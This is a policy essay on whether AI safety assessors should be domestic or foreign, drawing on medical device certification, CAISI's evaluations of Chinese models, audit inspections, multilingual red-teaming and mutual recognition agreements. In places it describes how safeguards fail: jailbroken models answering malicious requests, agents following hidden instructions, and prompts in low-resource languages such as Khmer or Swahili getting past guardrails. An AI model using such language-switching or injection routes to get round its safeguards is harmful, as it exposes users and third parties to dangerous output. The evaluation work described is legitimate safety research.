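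The PIP case is weak evidence for using domestic assessors, even though the certifier was foreign and the officials who caught the company were French. Those officials had reports of ruptures to follow up and could arrive without notice. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices themselves, though they had to act on signs of a fault. A French appeal court still found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. A French notified body that announced its visits might well have missed the silicone too. The case is also better evidence of poor inspection methods than of shopping for a lenient assessor, because it is unclear whether PIP picked TÜV Rheinland expecting an easy assessment.

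Journalists have tested more directly whether manufacturers can shop for a lenient assessor. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as a Chinese manufacturer with an artificial hip whose design shared the flaws of a recalled product. They found notified bodies in central Europe willing to approve it. A few years later the Dutch journalist Jet Schouten presented a net for mandarin oranges as a vaginal mesh implant, and three notified bodies indicated it could pass.

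The reporters were looking for failures, so their stories can't be used to estimate how common leniency was, but the hip case does suggest a motive. The supposed manufacturer was Chinese, so a central European assessor had no national pride or local politics to protect, and the prospect of a fee was apparently enough to make it lenient.

The EU responded to manufacturers shopping for lenient notified bodies by tightening supervision, while keeping their right to choose one abroad. From 2013, experts from the Commission and other member states joined the national authority in examining each notified body, so one lax country could no longer approve an assessor alone. The EU also called for surprise visits to manufacturers. The later Medical Device Regulation bars manufacturers from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and requires them to disclose earlier refusals.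 Annex VII of the AI Act likewise requires developers to declare that they have not made the same application to another notified body.

These measures make shopping harder without excluding anyone by origin. It is less certain whether they made notified bodies stricter, because nobody appears to have repeated the journalists' tests on a comparable scale since.

### American evaluations of Chinese models

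Home bias can also make an assessor too strict with foreign products. Such an assessor raises false alarms about foreign systems but does not necessarily miss faults in domestic ones. In AI, the main dispute over this kind of bias concerns CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow hidden instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

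Critics saw the report as slanted. Eric Hartford, a developer who adapts open models, objected that it presented DeepSeek as a security threat without evidence of spyware or hidden backdoors. In the announcement of the report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI carried out the evaluation under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which required it to study Chinese frontier models.

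CAISI's choice of tests is also open to criticism. It counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. It later used a similar measure in four languages on another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, according to its parent agency, NIST. The measure is useful to anyone worried about Chinese censorship, but it can't show which models are more politically biased overall, because an American model could repeat its own government's claims and still score well.

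None of this shows that the technical results are wrong. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and try the same attacks, so a large error in the 94% figure would be fairly easy to expose. Lutnick's remarks are evidence about how the government wanted to use the results, but they aren't evidence about how CAISI's staff obtained them.

CAISI gave more detail about its method in a later evaluation, which concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was level with models only about two months old. CAISI said it had chosen its benchmarks in advance and not for their results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. The table shows some of the results.

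| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

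The gap is small on the first three, which are well-known public tests, and large on the last three. CAISI built two of the last three, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps most of the other's questions private. One explanation is that DeepSeek tuned its model to public tests or trained on their questions, in which case the private tests measure its ability more accurately. Another is that CAISI's own tests favour American models. Outsiders can't fully check these explanations, because they can't run PortBench and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the challenges. DeepSeek also had a reason to report the benchmarks on which it did well.

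The strongest reply to the claim that CAISI is biased is that some of its findings favoured DeepSeek. In 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But in 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. An office that only wanted to discredit Chinese models could have left that comparison out.

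British involvement provides another partial check. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall on hacking tests, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. Britain has no frontier developer of its own to protect, but it is a close American ally and the two institutes worked together, so their report is not an independent replication. Results from an evaluator in, say, Singapore or Brazil would be more persuasive.

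Such an evaluator could help measure a home bias if it tested both countries' models. Suppose CAISI gave American models an average of 80 and Chinese models 60, while the outside evaluator gave them 76 and 62 on tests of the same skills. CAISI's gap would be 20 points and the outside evaluator's 14. The 6-point difference would suggest that one of them was biased, but not which one. Repeating the comparison with evaluators from several countries would show whether CAISI was the exception.

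The models that CAISI tests also differ in how it gets access to them. It can download DeepSeek's weights and publish what it likes without asking the company. It needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased American model, and could lose that access if it publishes a harsh report. CAISI would therefore have reason to be blunter about DeepSeek than about OpenAI even if it had no national bias. The US government as a whole is also sometimes harsh with American developers, as its order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed.

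### Origin compared with choice and pay

In these studies, who chooses, pays and checks the assessor seems to matter more than where the assessor comes from. The Gujarat reform removed about 80% of false passes without changing the auditors' origin. In Chile, one extra competitor halved the number of polluting cars that stations rejected. The home effects are smaller, at almost one step on a 21-step scale for sovereign ratings and 8% for clean opinions on Chinese companies that kept their auditor. The scales differ too much to rank the effects exactly. The Gujarat study is the most reliable of the group because it is the only one that assigned its treatment at random.

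An assessor's origin still matters where the government both protects the developer and controls the assessor. The Chinese audits come closest to that situation, but the companies chose their own auditors, local or non-local, so the effect of locality can't be fully separated from the effect of that choice. Every auditor in the Gujarat experiment was local, so it can't show whether auditors from another state or country would have been more honest under the old system, or whether home bias would persist under the new one.

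A study could separate the effect of an assessor's origin from the effect of being chosen by the developer if it assigned some domestic and some foreign assessors at random and let developers choose the rest from both groups. AI is better suited to this than most fields, because researchers can plant a known fault in a model and see which assessors report it. With 40 assessments in each of the four groups, differences as large as those found in Gujarat would be easy to see, but a bias of a few percentage points would not. The difficulty would be finding enough competent assessors who didn't know they were taking part in an experiment.

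Until someone runs such a study, a government worried about leniency has better reason to stop developers from choosing their assessors than to exclude foreign ones. An origin rule alone leaves the developer free to hire, pay and dismiss whichever domestic assessor it likes. The independence tests in the American IVO bills cover the assessor's ties to the industry, but the developer would still pick its IVO from the licensed firms. A regulator that assigned assessors by lottery could include foreign ones, because developers would be unable to seek out a lenient one abroad.

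## What a domestic assessor may do better

An origin rule might give a regulator power over assessors that it would lack if they were abroad, and might help with judging a chatbot's answers in a language such as Khmer. Stopping developers from choosing their assessors would reduce leniency but do neither. The work an origin rule guarantees could also build expertise at home. The evidence is better for supervision than for the other benefits, though it supports a right to inspect assessors more than a rule about their nationality.

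### Inspecting the inspectors

Financial auditing has the longest experience of supervising assessors across borders. The US Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation, to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and interview the staff. A foreign firm may audit a company listed in New York if it registers with the PCAOB, which inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions. The board can fine a firm or cancel its registration, and it doesn't need a foreign court's help to cancel a foreign firm's registration. In November 2026 it cancelled the registrations of 97 firms, its largest mass revocation so far (O'Bannon, 2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*).

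For years the Chinese authorities obstructed inspections of registered audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. If a government blocked inspections for three years in a row, the clients of auditors there would lose the right to trade on US markets. In December 2021 the PCAOB named 35 mainland firms and 28 in Hong Kong that it could not fully inspect, and the US securities regulator then identified more than 170 companies that used them, according to Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms*.

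China gave way in August 2022 and agreed that the PCAOB alone would choose what to inspect, and that its staff could see complete working papers and interview anyone who had worked on an audit. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), more than 30 of its staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong. They examined eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, including types that China had previously put off limits, such as audits of large state-owned companies.

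In seven of the eight audits, the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, according to the final reports published in May 2023. Inspectors select audits for their risk, so this is not a typical failure rate. Erica Williams, the PCAOB's chair, had said that the early findings resembled those from first inspections in other countries (PCAOB, 2022). The inspectors' access depends on continued political agreement. The board's current chair visited China in October 2026 as Washington stepped up its scrutiny of the deal, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026).

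Some governments allowed American inspections of auditors and others forbade them. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared the two groups among auditors of foreign companies subject to US securities rules. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated reported profits less. The two groups showed no observable difference before inspections began.

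More warnings could simply mean that inspected auditors became more cautious and raised more false alarms. The drop in profit manipulation is harder to explain that way. Countries that blocked inspectors may also have differed from the rest in ways that changed over the same period, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment like the one in Gujarat.

The improvement seems to have spread through the inspected firms to their clients without a US listing. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that audits of such clients in 55 countries improved after the PCAOB first inspected the auditor, by more than the threat of inspection alone could explain. Shroff, in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, starts from the same pattern, that companies outside American rules reported more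 reliably once their auditor was inspected. If AI assessors behave similarly, one country's inspections could improve evaluations for others.

### Nationality or inspectability

Lamoreaux's comparison shows a benefit from allowing the American regulator to inspect auditors. It is not evidence in favour of domestic auditors, because the auditors on both sides were foreign to that regulator. The benefit also appeared in countries that already had their own audit regulator, which suggests that being subject to a home regulator had not been enough.

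A government with little bargaining power could reply that such access is hard to get. The PCAOB couldn't fully inspect the Chinese firms registered with it until China's government agreed. The United States won that agreement by threatening to shut companies out of its capital markets. Kenya or Australia could hardly make a comparable threat, so either might reasonably prefer an assessor whose files and staff are on its own territory.

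The same difficulty could arise with American assessors of AI. A US evaluator might be unable to show an Australian inspector the results of a classified test, and an export order like the one in June 2026 could block the inspector's access to the model. An establishment rule would only partly solve this, because it would let the Australian regulator search the local subsidiary but not necessarily the parent company's records in California, where much of the testing may have taken place.

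A treaty could give small countries inspection rights that they couldn't win alone. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes one under which a network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company governance, and would have authority to pause development. Governments would have to concede much more than China did in 2022, when it opened only the files of audit firms.

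Comparing what an assessor gains and loses by being lenient helps separate the value of inspecting it from the value of being able to fine it. Suppose passing a faulty model protects $1 million in expected fees. If someone exposes the leniency, a domestic assessor loses $3 million in business and pays a $2 million fine, while a foreign one loses only the business.

| Chance of exposure | Expected cost to a domestic assessor | Expected cost to a foreign assessor |
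|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.5 million | $0.3 million |
| 30% | $1.5 million | $0.9 million |
| 40% | $2.0 million | $1.2 million |

At a 10% chance of exposure, leniency is profitable for both assessors. At 30% it is profitable only for the foreign assessor, and at 40% for neither. The power to fine therefore matters most when inspections are fairly good but not very good, and better inspections can make up for the lack of it.

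Hardly anyone inspects AI assessors yet, whether foreign or domestic. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with power to revoke an assessor's accreditation. Without such a body, a regulator has jurisdiction over a domestic firm but no staff to inspect it.

### Testing in other languages

Many safety evaluations use mainly English prompts. An official at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* that guardrails which hold in English can "quietly fail when users switch languages". The international network of AI safety institutes has measured this in two joint exercises.

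In early 2025, institutes from nine members of the network, including Japan, Kenya and the EU, tested two open models in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, copyright, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions. Singapore's institute ran the tests, and speakers of the languages at the participating institutes judged whether the responses were acceptable (Vij, Chua et al., 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Later that year, the network tested two models as agents that could use simulated tools, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. All the tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

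In November 2024, Singapore also ran a regional exercise in which 54 specialists in subjects such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asian countries, looked for cultural bias in four models. They wrote prompts like those of ordinary users, first in English and then in a language of their region, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). In a later round, more than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) gives the first observations from that round.

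A smaller automated study, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), gave a small Llama model the same 75 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog.

| Source | Measure | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vij and colleagues | Acceptable responses | Slightly better overall | Within about 10–15% of English |
| Seah and colleagues | Tasks that agents handled safely | About 40% | Average of about 35% for all nine languages, including English |
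| IMDA, 2024 exercise | Flagged responses that annotators confirmed as biased | 49.2% | 67.2% |
| IMDA, 2026 exercise | Time one participant took to extract data from an app | 1.09 hours | Immediate (Khmer) |
| *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* | Unsafe responses | 0 of 75 | 35 of 375 (9.3%) |

Results are usually better in English, but the margin varies widely. In the first joint exercise, the models protected privacy less well in English than in the other languages. In the second, only one of the two models did better in English, and a difference of two percentage points meant only about three tasks. The Khmer result comes from one participant and one app. The app revealed its secret when asked whether it knew any special words, whereas the attack in English had taken 58 different techniques.

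The two Singaporean percentages from 2024 cover only responses that participants flagged as biased and annotators then accepted or rejected, so they are not failure rates. People connected with IMDA graded the English entries, while each country's own annotator graded the regional-language ones. Some of the gap could come from stricter grading in English, or from participants writing better prompts in their own language.

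The joint exercises give clearer evidence that evaluations need human speakers. When Vij and colleagues had an AI model judge the same responses as the human annotators, the two disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones. In the most common disagreement, the AI judge accepted a response that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. In the agent tests, AI judges disagreed with people most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and were usually too lenient. An evaluator without speakers of these languages could run the whole test automatically and still pass unsafe behaviour.

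Finding some faults also requires cultural knowledge. In the 2024 exercise, Thai participants gave a model a false and insulting explanation of an idiom about older women, and the model repeated the insult as fact. A tester who relied on a translation would probably have seen nothing wrong. Indian participants asked to test for caste bias, which was not among the organisers' original categories.

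### Local assessors or local testers

An evaluation can use native speakers who live abroad, but for questions of local law or custom it may need someone who works in the country. Canada's institute assessed the Cantonese responses, with prompts written for Hong Kong readers, but its staff judged the responses by Canadian law and customs, which made some prompts useless. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had already expired in Canada. The poem is still in copyright in Britain, so a British assessor might have marked the same response differently.

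That person can belong to an international team. Singapore's 2024 exercise combined experts and partner institutions from nine countries with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that supplied the testing platform and helped to analyse the results. An origin rule would not guarantee such a mix. The EU's establishment rule, for instance, admits a firm in Munich that employs no Maltese speakers. Requiring assessors to include competent speakers would address the problem directly.

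Weak safeguards in one language also endanger people who don't speak it. Someone in Chicago can use a translation program to turn a harmful request into Swahili, send it to a model and translate the answer back. A country that accepted only its own assessors, testing only in its own languages, would miss weaknesses that attackers could use against it.

Local testers may still have too little say in what the team tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the roles of ten member institutes in the network's three published exercises. The institutes that led an exercise always ran the models too. For the agent tests, Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks, some on phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Kiswahili, the language Kenya's staff knew best, was among the languages in which the AI judges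 were least reliable.

The published records don't show whether Kenya wanted a larger role. Canada has no record of running a model in these exercises either, so this isn't simply a division between rich and poor countries. Adan and colleagues recommend giving each participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the work. This would give local experts more control without excluding foreign ones.

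### Building capacity at home

The usual argument for protecting a new industry is that it can't compete with established foreign firms until it gains experience, and can't gain experience without customers. An origin rule supplies those customers. Economists generally attach two conditions to this argument. John Stuart Mill held that the industry must eventually be able to survive without protection, and Charles Bastable added that the later gains must exceed the cost of protection.

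Testing and certification markets offer little evidence that protection meets either condition. India gained some telecoms security laboratories, but only after more than a decade of postponed deadlines, and it is unclear how good their testing is. China's laboratories are a more obvious commercial success, since they test most of the electronic devices that enter the American market. But they are close to the factories, and some belong to Western groups, so China's local-testing rules may not explain much of this success. The British government abandoned its own mark for most goods before anyone could see whether a domestic industry would grow under its protection.

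UK AISI is a better example of how to build capacity in AI evaluation. Britain used public money to build it into one of the largest evaluation teams in the world, and left developers free to hire foreign evaluators. A poorer country may find this hard to copy, but an origin rule would not provide the money either.

Money alone may not be enough. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve AI evaluation projects concerning Africa, and they argue that the problem is partly one of control, because more resources on the same terms would leave outsiders deciding what to test and how. All twelve projects also depended on temporary resources, such as research grants or free computing credits. One group that built a benchmark for African languages had to combine five short-term sources of support. None of the projects had a documented permanent team with its own computing power and a multi-year mandate.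 Kenya's AI safety institute has the team and the mandate, but no documented computing power of its own. The researchers call for long-term funding, dedicated computing and more control over priorities.

The research also offers some support for starting small. A South African team tested how well models recognize sentiment in African languages, using university hardware, some rented computing and volunteer annotators, and kept control of its methods and results. But none of the twelve projects documented access to an unreleased model or to the internals of a proprietary one. A country could develop language testing fairly cheaply and still be years from evaluating frontier models before release.

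An origin rule does the most harm while new domestic evaluators are still catching up with foreign ones. Suppose a country needs evaluations of ten models a year, each with one serious fault. Established foreign evaluators miss 20% of the faults. A new domestic evaluator misses 50% in its first year, 40% in its second and 30% in its third, and then catches up. If the country admits only the domestic evaluator from the start, it misses 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 faults in three years instead of 6.

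Catching up will take longer if the foreign evaluators keep improving too. If the gap of 30 percentage points closes by only 5 points a year, the rule leads to about 10 extra missed faults over six years. A protected evaluator may also improve more slowly than one that faces competition, since its clients can't switch to a better evaluator.

The country could instead pay both evaluators while the domestic one learns. At $1 million for each extra evaluation, this would cost $30 million over three years and avoid the six extra missed faults. The domestic team would still get regular work, and it would probably learn faster by comparing its findings with those of experienced evaluators than by working alone. The cost would also appear in a budget, whereas faults that a weak evaluator missed might stay hidden for years.

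Domestic evaluators have some value as insurance against losing access to foreign ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that foreign evaluators become unavailable for the whole year. In such a year, a country without its own evaluators would miss all ten faults instead of two. Having domestic evaluators would therefore catch an extra 0.8 faults a year on average, and it would take seven or eight years to make up for the six faults missed while building that capacity under an origin rule. A country that paid both domestic and foreign evaluators would have the same insurance without missing those six faults.

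Having domestic evaluators protects a country against losing foreign evaluators, but not against losing access to foreign models. In September 2026, UK AISI had experienced staff and its own tests, but still could not test Mythos 5.1 before its launch. For a country with no frontier developer, training evaluators is of limited use unless foreign developers, or the governments that control them, agree to give those evaluators access.

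## Ways to admit foreign assessors under conditions

A government can admit foreign assessors and still keep much of the protection it wants from an origin rule. Some methods need a treaty or an international scheme, while others need only a contract or a clause in the licensing rules. Treaties have the longest record, mostly in product safety. Many stalled because regulators did not trust assessors whom another government had chosen.

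### How a mutual recognition agreement works

Under a mutual recognition agreement, an assessor in the exporting country tests products against the importing country's rules, and the importing country accepts the result without a second test. Neither country changes its rules. If the EU and the United States had such an agreement for AI, an American firm could certify a system against the EU AI Act, but the system would still have to meet any American requirements.

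The exporting country's government usually picks the assessors. In this example, a US agency would examine the firm against European criteria, designate it and notify the European Commission. The EU could challenge the choice or suspend recognition, but from day to day it would depend on the US agency to notice if the firm's work got worse.

More than 130 mutual recognition agreements exist, according to *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016). Governments rarely report on how they use them, and a signed agreement may have little practical effect. An agreement between the EU and Japan on electrical goods, for example, was formally in operation although neither side seemed to have designated any assessors.

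### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

The best-documented case is the 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States. It covered six sectors, each with a trial period in which the two sides were supposed to gain confidence in each other's assessors.

| Sector | Trial period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | 24 months | In operation since December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | 24 months | In operation since December 2000 |
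| Recreational boats | 18 months | In operation from 2000 to 2006 |
| Electrical safety | 24 months | Never in operation |
| Medical devices | 3 years, then 2 more | Defunct since 2003 |
| Inspections of medicine factories | 3 years | In operation since November 2017, after renegotiation |

Telecoms equipment and electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) were the easiest because both rely on physical measurements and telecoms companies increasingly followed international standards. The US standards agency, NIST, published criteria for American laboratories, and those it designated had the same standing as their European counterparts. By June 2001 the United States had designated 23 bodies for telecoms and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility. In August 2025 the EU confirmed that American bodies could also assess the cybersecurity of radio equipment under the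 telecoms part, according to Thomson Reuters' *EU and US launch broad trade framework*. The EU therefore lets some assessors in the United States do a notified body's work, including on cybersecurity.

American boat builders hardly used the agreement. They needed a European certificate but already got one through subcontracting arrangements with European assessors they had known for years, and they saw no reason to switch. The boat section of the agreement stopped operating in 2006, after the EU added noise and emissions limits that it didn't cover. An agreement on AI evaluation would face this problem far more often, because the dangers and the test methods change every few months.

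Mutual recognition for electrical safety failed because of a dispute over who should check the laboratories. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, approves the laboratories that certify electrical equipment for American workplaces. European authorities forwarded applications from 15 countries with little review, and most were not in English. OSHA rejected several as incomplete or in the wrong language, and insisted on visiting the laboratories itself. The European Commission objected that OSHA had agreed to rely on European authorities for those visits. The agreement's text supported the Commission, but the careless applications gave OSHA reason to doubt the European checks. Some American manufacturers also opposed recognition because OSHA's system shielded them from foreign competitors.

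The Commission later proposed that OSHA accept manufacturers' own declarations of safety for some products, but OSHA (2010) refused. OSHA does approve foreign laboratories after examining them itself, and it recognised a Japanese one in July 2025 (PolicyRisk, *Japan’s JET Lab Joins OSHA’s Official Safety-Testing Club*, 2025). OSHA apparently objected to relying on another government's judgement, not to foreign laboratories as such. An AI regulator with the staff to examine foreign evaluators could likewise license them one at a time, without a treaty.

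The plan for medical devices would have let private European bodies do some reviews for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), consumer groups called this unacceptable because it moved a public regulator's duties to private firms in another country. They also warned that an agreement could make it harder for both sides to improve their procedures. This second objection is more serious for AI. An agreement could meet it by letting each side change its test methods without the other's consent, but assessors abroad would then have to keep up with both sides' methods.

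### How drug inspections eventually succeeded

The part on medicines concerned government inspectors, not private assessors. The FDA and its European counterparts both inspect drug factories, and each wanted to stop repeating the other's visits. The FDA would not accept a European country's inspectors until they had trained and inspected alongside its own. The two sides did not finish this in the trial period, so the plan lapsed and they cooperated informally instead.

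The EU and the US revived their mutual recognition agreement on pharmaceutical inspections in 2017. The FDA approved a few countries first and added the others as it finished assessing them, ending with Slovakia in July 2019, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). The whole assessment took five years, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*. Veterinary medicines followed between May 2023 and May 2026. Since October 2025, European authorities may also rely on FDA inspections of factories in other parts of the world.

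Both sides can still inspect a factory in the other's territory whenever they think it necessary, and the arrangement does not yet cover human vaccines. This arrangement would be a good model for UK AISI and CAISI, which are also public bodies. They could accept each other's results for one kind of danger at a time and keep the right to repeat any test. The comparison is less useful for private evaluators, because a drug inspector doesn't depend on the manufacturer for future work.

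### Why agreements stall

Pelkmans and Correia de Brito (2015) calculate in *Transatlantic MRAs* that the 1998 agreement covered only about a fifth of the trade that negotiators had in mind. They conclude that regulators must be satisfied, during and after the negotiations, that an agreement will not weaken their work on health and safety. Trade officials and exporters get most of the benefit of recognition, while a regulator that accepts a bad foreign certificate takes the blame at home. Political leaders can sign an agreement over a regulator's doubts, but making an independent agency carry it out is difficult.

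Large differences between the two sides' rules make this worse, because a foreign assessor then has to learn an unfamiliar system. In 2004 the Commission decided to stop seeking agreements of the 1998 type with the United States, preferring sectors where the rules already matched. An agreement that year on about 49 types of marine equipment was fairly easy to conclude because both sides followed International Maritime Organization rules. AI has no comparable shared rules, so an AI agreement today would probably fail, as the electrical safety arrangement did.

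A working agreement can also lapse for political reasons, as the one between Switzerland and the EU did for medical devices in 2021. The two signed an updated version on 2 March 2026, according to MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026), but it takes effect only when a broader package does.

This history is evidence about whether governments will accept foreign assessments, not about how accurate those assessments are. Correia de Brito and colleagues measure trade and implementation but give no figures for faults that recognised laboratories missed.

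### Common Criteria and the limits of 2014

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A manufacturer hires a private laboratory that its national certification body has licensed. The laboratory examines the product, and the certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, the other member countries accept that certificate. Experts from other members periodically check each certification body, partly by following real evaluations.

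A country can join the Common Criteria arrangement without certifying anything itself. Common Criteria's *News and Events* reports that Cyprus did so in August 2025. Such a member benefits from foreign expertise without paying for a national system, but it has no laboratories of its own if foreign ones become unavailable.

The standard has seven assurance levels. At level 2, evaluators study a description of the product's design, repeat some of the manufacturer's tests and look for fairly obvious weaknesses. At level 4, they also examine source code and try harder to break in. At higher levels, evaluators therefore need deeper access and rely more on their own skill and judgement.

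The original arrangement of 2000 covered certificates up to level 4. In September 2014 the members reduced this to level 2, except for products evaluated against a shared profile, as explained in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). A shared profile sets out the security requirements for one type of product, such as disk encryption, and usually comes with detailed tests. Experts from governments, manufacturers and laboratories write it together. Members can still issue certificates at higher levels, but other countries don't have to accept the additional assurance.

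The members wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce at reasonable cost. Two laboratories could both award level 4 after doing different work, and a foreign buyer couldn't easily tell which had been thorough. A shared profile reduces this problem by specifying what to test and how. The same problem would arise between two laboratories in one country, so the 2014 limits suggest distrust of the method more than distrust of foreigners. But a government can at least inspect a domestic laboratory it doubts.

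Smaller groups of countries have been willing to trust each other further. Several European governments with long experience of testing smart cards continued to accept each other's certificates at much higher levels. But even close partners make exceptions where mistakes are dangerous. Australia and New Zealand generally allow any product that is legal in one country to be sold in the other, but in 2010 they made permanent their exemptions for medicines, hazardous substances, road vehicles and gas appliances.

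A similar scheme for AI could cover tests with a fixed set of questions and an answer key. It could hardly cover an open-ended search for ways around a model's safeguards, because the result depends on the team. Automatic recognition would then apply mainly to the evaluations that regulators could most easily repeat themselves, not to those for which they most need foreign experts.

A shared profile for AI could narrow the gap. It might require, for example, that people with specified experience spend at least 300 hours attacking a version of the model without safeguards. Regulators would then know how much effort went into a finding of "no serious weakness", though a more talented team would still find more in the same time. Common Criteria profiles are public, but the test questions for AI would have to stay secret.

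### What accreditation proves

Accreditation networks offer a way to recognize foreign assessors with less diplomacy. National accreditation bodies check laboratories and certifiers. For decades they belonged to two worldwide associations, ILAC for laboratories and inspection bodies and IAF for certifiers, which merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation at the start of 2026. Before signing the network's recognition arrangement, an accreditation body must let experts from other countries examine how it operates. Signatories treat each other's accreditations as equivalent.

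A signature shows that peers found the accreditation body competent in certain fields, not that every laboratory it accredits is good or that a particular test result is right. Suppose the peers are right about 95% of accreditation bodies, a sound accreditation body is right about 95% of laboratories, and a competent laboratory gets 95% of its tests right. Then all three are right for only about 86% of results (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Some of the other results will still be correct by luck, but a regulator who sees only the accreditation mark can't tell which.

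The arrangement also doesn't bind regulators, who can refuse an accredited foreign laboratory unless a law or treaty obliges them to accept it. The EU's trade agreement with Canada creates such a duty in many sectors. It relies on accreditation under international standards and so avoids most of the slow designation procedures of 1998. Correia de Brito and colleagues call this a new model of mutual recognition. It could work for AI if accreditation bodies knew how to judge an AI evaluator.

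Accreditation bodies can so far vouch for foreign AI assessors only in part. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 describes how a company should manage AI, and a companion standard from 2025 sets requirements for the firms that certify companies against it. But a company can have an orderly management system and still release a dangerous model. Accreditation bodies have also begun to assess competence in biometric AI, and have accredited DEKRA and the British BSI. There appears to be no internationally agreed accreditation for testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, and an accreditation body would need experts from the same small pool as the evaluators to create one.

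Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. Endorsements would let a regulator accept a foreign team for biology without also trusting it on cybersecurity.

### Arrangements that need no treaty

A regulator has authority over a local subsidiary, though not necessarily over the group's staff and records abroad. Testing groups can move work between their subsidiaries fairly easily. In March 2026, for example, a German unit of TÜV SÜD gave up its OSHA recognition, and its certifications passed to the group's American company, according to PolicyRisk's *Testing Firm Voluntarily Exits US Safety Certification* (2026).

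Subcontracting keeps a domestic assessor responsible while foreign specialists do part of the work. It was the faster route for American boat builders, and Pelkmans and Correia de Brito think such market alternatives are often cheaper and quicker than formal designation and no less competent. However, the domestic firm may not understand what it signs. A lead assessor without a biologist can check that a subcontractor delivered its report on time, but not that it tested the right threats. Subcontracting also depends on the details of the law. The FRONTIER Act bill, for instance, would require subcontractors to meet the same obligations as the licensed assessor.

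In a joint team, domestic assessors work alongside foreign experts, see how they reach their conclusions and can learn from them, as the FDA expected from its joint inspections. A joint team can hide disagreement, however, if it publishes only a compromise. The two sides could prevent this by each writing down their own findings before discussing them.

Secure on-site review addresses the risk of theft. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could analyse material too sensitive even for that and give the auditors a summary. Companies already give financial auditors and potential buyers access to secrets on controlled terms. But a secure room can make testing worse if evaluators can't bring their own software or keep enough records to check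 their results later. On-site review also doesn't help under a nationality rule like the US order of June 2026.

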